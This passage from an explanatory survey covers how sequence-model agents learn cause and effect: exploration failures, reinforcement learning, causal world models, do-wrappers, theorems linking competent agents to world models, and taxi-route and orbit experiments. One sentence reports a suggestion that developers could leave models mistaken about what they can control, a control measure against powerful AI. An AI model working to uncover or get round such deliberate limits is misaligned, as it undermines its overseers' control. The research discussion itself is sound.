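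*Failing to Explore* (2026) finds that simple strategies also beat language models at searching for the highest point of an unknown function. A model often settled near a local peak and used most of its remaining attempts there. Together, these results confirm that poor exploration is common, but they give little reason to attribute most of it to self-delusion.

### What reinforcement learning changes

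In reinforcement learning after pretraining, the model trains on histories it wrote itself. A program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model chose those tokens without knowing θ, so when it guesses "Maxwell", it is right no more often than chance. Relying on the guess therefore earns a poor score, while opening the paper earns a better one. The score serves a similar purpose to the expert's answers in counterfactual teaching, but nobody has to tell the model what an informed expert would have written.

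This works only if the score depends on the facts, as it did in the switch game, where the lock determined which attempts counted as failures. Ortega and colleagues warn that if developers simply add a model's own text to its training data, further training will confirm its delusions. A language model may also keep its bad habit if the people who score its answers cannot check who wrote the paper and prefer a confident reply.

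Rewards also have to favour the behaviour that developers want. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, reinforcement learning increased the share of arms that the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points. It also reduced how often the model chose the most frequent arm in its context from 70% to 35% when that arm had appeared at most ten times, but the rate stayed high after many repetitions. An extra point for trying each new arm rewarded exploration directly, which raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70%.

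Douglas and colleagues mention that developers could leave the two flaws in place on purpose, so that a powerful model would be mistaken about what it can control or which long plans it could carry out.

### Agents that work for a day

The leading models of 2026 undergo extensive reinforcement learning and usually reason before they act. As agents, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They would be very unlikely to succeed if each mistake made the next much more probable and went uncorrected.

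Sinha and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, in which every step succeeds with probability p and any error ruins the task. The chance of finishing falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps if p is 0.99 and 693 if p is 0.999. A programming agent may take far more steps, so it must either make very few errors or correct them as it goes. GPT-5, from 2025, could add up more than 2,000 numbers in a single answer when it reasoned first.

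Programming also provides informative observations. If an agent tries to fix a bug based on a guess about its cause and the test still fails, the failure is strong evidence against the guess. As in the bandit with very reliable payouts, a false belief seldom lasts. The theory predicts more trouble where nothing contradicts a guess, for example when an agent misremembers a source, assumes what a user wanted, or notes early on that a file is unimportant and never opens it again. The agent may then treat its own note as if it came from someone who had read the file. The bandit and laboratory experiments used smaller models or little reasoning, so they do not show how often this happens in current agents.

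### Language models as simulators

An agent can also use a language model to predict the result of an action before taking it. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) studies agents that work with several connected systems, such as a shop's payment and delivery services. In the shop's records, a shipment may usually follow a payment update. Suppose this is because staff approve payments only after checking the stock, and the records don't include the check. An agent that approves a payment without checking should not expect a shipment, but a model trained on the records will predict one.

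They prove that even the best predictor of the records has a minimum error here, which grows with the square of the hidden factor's influence. This error passes to every system that depends on the first one, and may grow or shrink as it does. In an artificial system, raising the hidden factor's strength from 0 to 1 increased the squared error of a model trained on recorded sequences from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model that used the true causal links stayed at 0.04.

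Their method, Causal Compose, records what changes in other systems after the agent acts on one of them, and keeps the links it can confirm. Before each action, it checks the action's prerequisites, uses these links to predict its effects, and prompts the agent to revise the action if it finds a conflict. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed.

| Help given to the agent | Online shop | Airline | Household tasks |
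|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 38.1 | 18.2 | 41.8 |
| Model of recorded sequences | 33.3 | 33.3 | 37.3 |
| The true causal links | 52.4 | 23.8 | 42.5 |
| Causal Compose | 54.9 | 39.1 | 49.6 |

Causal Compose did best in all three, beating even the agent that received the true links, so correct causal knowledge cannot be the whole reason. Presentation also had a large effect. In a separate test on the shop and airline benchmark, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of an agent with the true links from 45% to 75% without changing the links. Song and Cai describe most of these results as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings. Their guarantee for finding links limits only the risk of missing a real one, not the number of false ones.

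### Imposing the meaning of an action

A model may also misrepresent the action itself, even if the data contain no hidden confounder. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tests a simple correction called a do-wrapper. For example, if an agent's action is to set a server's cache size to 8, the program first uses the model to predict the next state without any action. The model predicts a cache size of 4 and a certain load and response time. The program replaces the 4 with 8, leaves the other values alone, and runs the model from there. The model then only has to predict how a server with that cache size will behave, without having to interpret "set the cache to 8".

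Madapathi tested the wrapper in seven artificial systems with 10 or 20 variables each. A planner simulated every candidate action for three steps, discarded those that would break a safety limit, and took no action if none remained. The table shows how often the planner still broke the limit, scaled so that 0 matches planning with the true system and 1 matches assuming that actions change nothing. An arrow shows the effect of adding the wrapper.

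| Model used for planning | 10 variables | 20 variables | 10 variables, two set at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network with compressed states | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.72 → 0.57 | 0.40 → 0.28 |
| Network in the style of Dreamer | 0.49 → 0.38 | 0.77 → 0.53 | 0.48 → 0.36 |
| Small transformer | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.81 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.37 |
| Causal model of the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The wrapper helped every ordinary network, particularly in the larger systems and when the planner set two variables at once, which never happened in training. The causal model didn't need the wrapper because it learned a separate rule for each variable and had the correct meaning of an action built in. It was still safer than the wrapped networks, although its lead over the best of them in the first column could be due to chance. A version that had to learn its own compressed variables did worst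 without the wrapper, scoring 0.68 in the smaller systems, because setting one of its internal variables did not correspond to setting the real one.

These systems suited the causal model unusually well because they met its assumptions. An earlier version of the paper reported a 36-fold improvement in safety. Madapathi withdrew that result after finding that the causal model had learned no links and that the test mostly measured how well models handled unfamiliar values. The new experiments did not include language models. To use the wrapper with one, a developer would need to translate each tool call into the variables it sets. This is easy for a database field but much harder for an email to a customer.

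The training data came from randomly chosen actions, so the experiments did not test hidden confounding. The wrapper would not remove such confounding. If the model were trained on the icy-road log, a program could overwrite the car's speed with "slow" before the model predicts how often an accident follows. The prediction would still be 0.091 instead of 0.055, because the driver in the log usually slowed down for ice.

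## Whether prediction can teach cause and effect

An agent can learn what its actions cause by trying them out, but a sequence model gets most of its training from recordings of what others did. A sceptic might argue that such a model can never know the effects of its own actions:

1. The training data are observational: they show which actions people chose and what followed.
2. Observational data do not settle what would follow if someone set the action from outside.
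3. A model can know only what its training data settle.
4. A predictor therefore cannot know what its actions cause.

Judea Pearl made an argument of this kind in 2018. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote his view that the training objective makes no difference to a system that learns from observed data while "making no reference to the world outside the data". They agree that learning from recordings has limits but reject his conclusion.

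The strongest part of the argument is the claim that observational data do not determine the effects of actions. The causal hierarchy theorem supports this claim for anyone who makes no causal assumptions. However, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) cites earlier work showing that the data do set upper and lower bounds on an effect. In the icy-road log, for example, 4.55% of all trips were slow and ended in an accident. Those trips would have gone the same way under an order to drive slowly, but nobody knows how the fast half would have gone. The accident rate under such an order therefore lies between 4.55% and 54.55%. For an order to drive fast, the range is 2.85% to 52.85%. The true rates, 5.5% and 16.5%, lie within these ranges, but the ranges overlap too much to guide a driver. With two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, bounds of this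 kind never show which action is better.

### Records of other people's experiments

The claim that the training data are observational is much weaker. Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin to set a car's speed before each of 10,000 runs, half of them on ice, and publishes the accident rates. A model trained on the published table learns the true effects of speed without driving a car. Lampinen and colleagues argue that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. The text that language models learn from contains many experiments, including scientific articles and accounts of how someone tracked down a software bug.

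Such text also contains a lot of ordinary observation, and a model that blends the two will learn a mixture of both rates. Even a record of an intervention can mislead if the person who intervened knew something the record omits.

Lampinen and colleagues mainly dispute the assumption that a model can know only what its training data establish. A model that can act before it has to commit to a decision does not need to know the effects in advance, as long as it knows how to find them out.

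The test used five variables, A to E, linked by causal arrows that changed from one episode to the next. In the first phase of an episode, the agent could set one variable at a time to 4 or −4 and see how the others responded. In the second phase, a cue indicated one variable, and the agent had to make it as large as possible. An expert program demonstrated the task by intervening on every variable in turn and then choosing the best setting. A transformer learned from these demonstrations by behaviour cloning alone.

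In the training data, D never influenced E, directly or indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the tests, E depended mainly on D. The model therefore had to rely on the results of its own experiments rather than on a pattern that held in every demonstration. It earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the best policy more closely than four simpler rules did, two based on the size of earlier results and two on correlations. A further test showed that the model had to intervene during the episode rather than only watch the variables.

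The model also learned which experiments to run. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the expert experimented only on those. When given combinations of five that did not appear in training, the model soon learned to test each relevant variable once and none of the others.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, a player changes the colour, shape or texture of an object to find out which property earns a reward. The prompt contained four example games, in which the rewarded property was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could identify the third property when it earned the reward in a new game, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

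Cloning was safe here for the same reason as in Algorithm Distillation. The expert's experiments did not depend on the hidden arrows, and the learner could see from their results nearly everything that determined the expert's final choice. The result also doesn't contradict the theorem about observational data, because the model received interventional data from the demonstrations and then from its own experiments.

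The causal systems in these tests were small and had no feedback loops, and only a few experiments were possible. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also learn by acting to develop more robust strategies. The sceptic's argument also still applies where an agent cannot experiment first. For example, a self-driving car should not brake hard in traffic to test whether the road is icy.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

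Some researchers instead ask what an agent must have learned if it already acts well. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970 shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state in a fixed way, which might mean doing the same thing in every state. The theorem is often said to prove much more, namely that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls.

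Their own theorem concerns a single decision that does not affect the environment it depends on, such as a diagnosis or a forecast. It also assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. The main premise is that the agent still makes the best decision after an outside intervention on any of the relevant variables, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent is told what has changed but gets no chance to practise. For almost every environment, the agent's decisions then determine the causal graph of all the variables that influence the outcome, along with every probability in it.

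The proof recovers this model by finding the point at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether a road is icy. We tell it that we will make the air freezing with probability q, and otherwise keep the road dry. If freezing air causes ice 80% of the time, the road will be icy with probability 0.8q, so the best guess switches from "dry" to "icy" at q = 0.625. We can then calculate the probability that freezing air causes ice, ½ ÷ 0.625 = 0.8, without asking the agent about causes. If freezing air accompanied ice without causing it, changing the air would not affect the guess in this way.

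An agent whose decisions fall slightly short of the best gives an approximate causal model. When the shortfall is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions after a known change.

This result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, and together the two partly support the sceptic. Suppose medical records show that a disease and a symptom go together. A drug that suppresses the symptom would prevent the disease if the symptom causes it, but not if the disease causes the symptom. The records may fit both explanations, so no method of training on them can guarantee good diagnoses once the drug is in use. Richens and Everitt accept that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine.

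Knowing the effect of every available action may not be enough either. Bellot and colleagues construct two worlds in which treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. How often each result occurs together with high or low blood pressure is also the same in both worlds. Then a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value. In one world, A now works for 20% of patients and B for 80%. In the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. An agent could have tested both treatments thoroughly before this change and still not know which to prescribe after it.

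### What an agent must know to reach many goals

Zhu notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a precise version of this for agents that take many steps. Their theorem rests on the following premises:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes the state fully.
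- The agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and faces transition probabilities that never change.
- The agent accepts goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, including choices between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The agent's policy then determines the probability P of each next state, given the current state and action, with an error of at most

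√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a fixed δ, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For a transition that happens half the time and an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate, the bound is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on all goals of 10,001 steps must still encode the transition's probability to within about 0.02.

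Richens and colleagues extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot's push closes a drawer 80% of the time. The robot can succeed by pressing a red button and then closing the drawer at most k times in 100 pushes, or by pressing a blue button and then closing it more than k times. A competent robot presses blue when k is low and red when k is high, and it switches near k = 80. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, where both options are about equally likely to succeed. The number of closures in n pushes typically varies by an amount proportional to √n, so the probability estimated from the switch point has an error of order 1/√n. For a nearly perfect agent, the error is smaller, of order δ/√n + 1/n.

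The method worked in a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, even though the trained agents did not meet the competence premise because they failed some goals completely. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that only have to bring about the right next state. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can be optimal without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The recovered model also leaves out some causal knowledge. If two variables change at the same time, an agent can plan well without knowing which one influences the other. It would need to know this to adapt to an intervention on one of them, so adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

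Both theorems start from agents that already act well and show that such agents must have a model. They do not show that a good predictor will act well. The icy-road model predicted the accidents in its log perfectly but would still have driven worse than the driver it learned from. The assumption of full observation also excludes the hidden information that caused that failure. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, but it also assumes capable agents.

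### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Experiments can partly answer whether training on prediction produces such a model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of New York taxi rides. Each sequence gave the origin, the destination and then every turn, such as "north" or "south-east". Vafa and colleagues use "world model" more loosely than in the theorems, to mean the states and rules behind a sequence, which here means the street map.

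Nearly all the models' next turns were legal, and a model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. These results suggested that the models had learned the map, but legal next turns are weak evidence of that. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

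They therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes reach the same junction on the way to the same destination, any legal continuation of one is also legal for the other. The table gives each model's score on this test, where 1 is perfect. It also gives the share of each model's routes that remained valid when random legal turns replaced some of the model's own.

| Training routes | Same-junction score | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
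|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. When they instead added random errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction was much more sensible.

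A detour is an intervention because someone other than the model chooses the turn. The results fit the earlier point about action coverage. A log of shortest routes almost never shows what happens after a turn away from the destination, while a random walk includes many such turns. The random-walk models also had far more training data, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They could read the taxi's current junction from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of junctions. The model also used this information. When they changed the encoded position to a different junction next to the destination, the model usually chose the correct turn from that junction.

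The model's errors came mostly from losing track of its position. It stores thousands of junctions in overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the true junction weakens, the pattern for another can take over. This happened most often after at least 60 turns with the destination still at least 20 turns away. Repeated detours put the taxi in this situation, which made up only 0.1% of the training data. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal throughout a journey, success in a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%. An incoherent map reconstructed from a model's routes therefore doesn't prove that the model's internal map is incoherent.

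This defence does not apply to the models trained on shortest routes. The same method could reliably read only 13% and 17% of junctions from their activity, and almost none of their journeys with detours succeeded. All of these models learned by predicting the next turn, so the objective alone did not determine whether they learned a usable map. A map also helps an agent only if it can keep track of where it is.

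### Planetary orbits and forces

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. They then trained it further on a small number of true gravitational forces to see how it would generalise from them.

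The model predicted forces poorly. A program that searches for formulas to fit the predicted forces found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In three of the five, the force did not depend on distance. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search found the correct law. Some of the difficulty may come from the recordings, because the force on a light planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path hardly does.

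The same study suggests that models may learn only as much about a state as prediction requires. Vafa and colleagues took a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello and trained it further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but still gave the correct set of legal next moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes in design affect what a transformer learns about orbits. The earlier model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They studied a simpler case, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun.

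The model still did not work like Newton's theory when given 100 past positions. Its internal activity encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly. When it was given only the last two positions, the pattern reversed, and it encoded the force almost perfectly. Two positions are enough to work out the planet's motion but too few to fit an ellipse reliably.

The model with the longer memory, which described the orbit, predicted more accurately than the one that computed the force, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. If a collision knocked the planet onto a new orbit, a model that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would at first rely mostly on positions from the old orbit, while a model that computes the force would need only two positions from the new one. Liu and colleagues likewise speculate that models based on forces would cope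 better with situations outside their training data. If they are right, the model that predicted undisturbed orbits more accurately would be less reliable for predicting the effects of a push.
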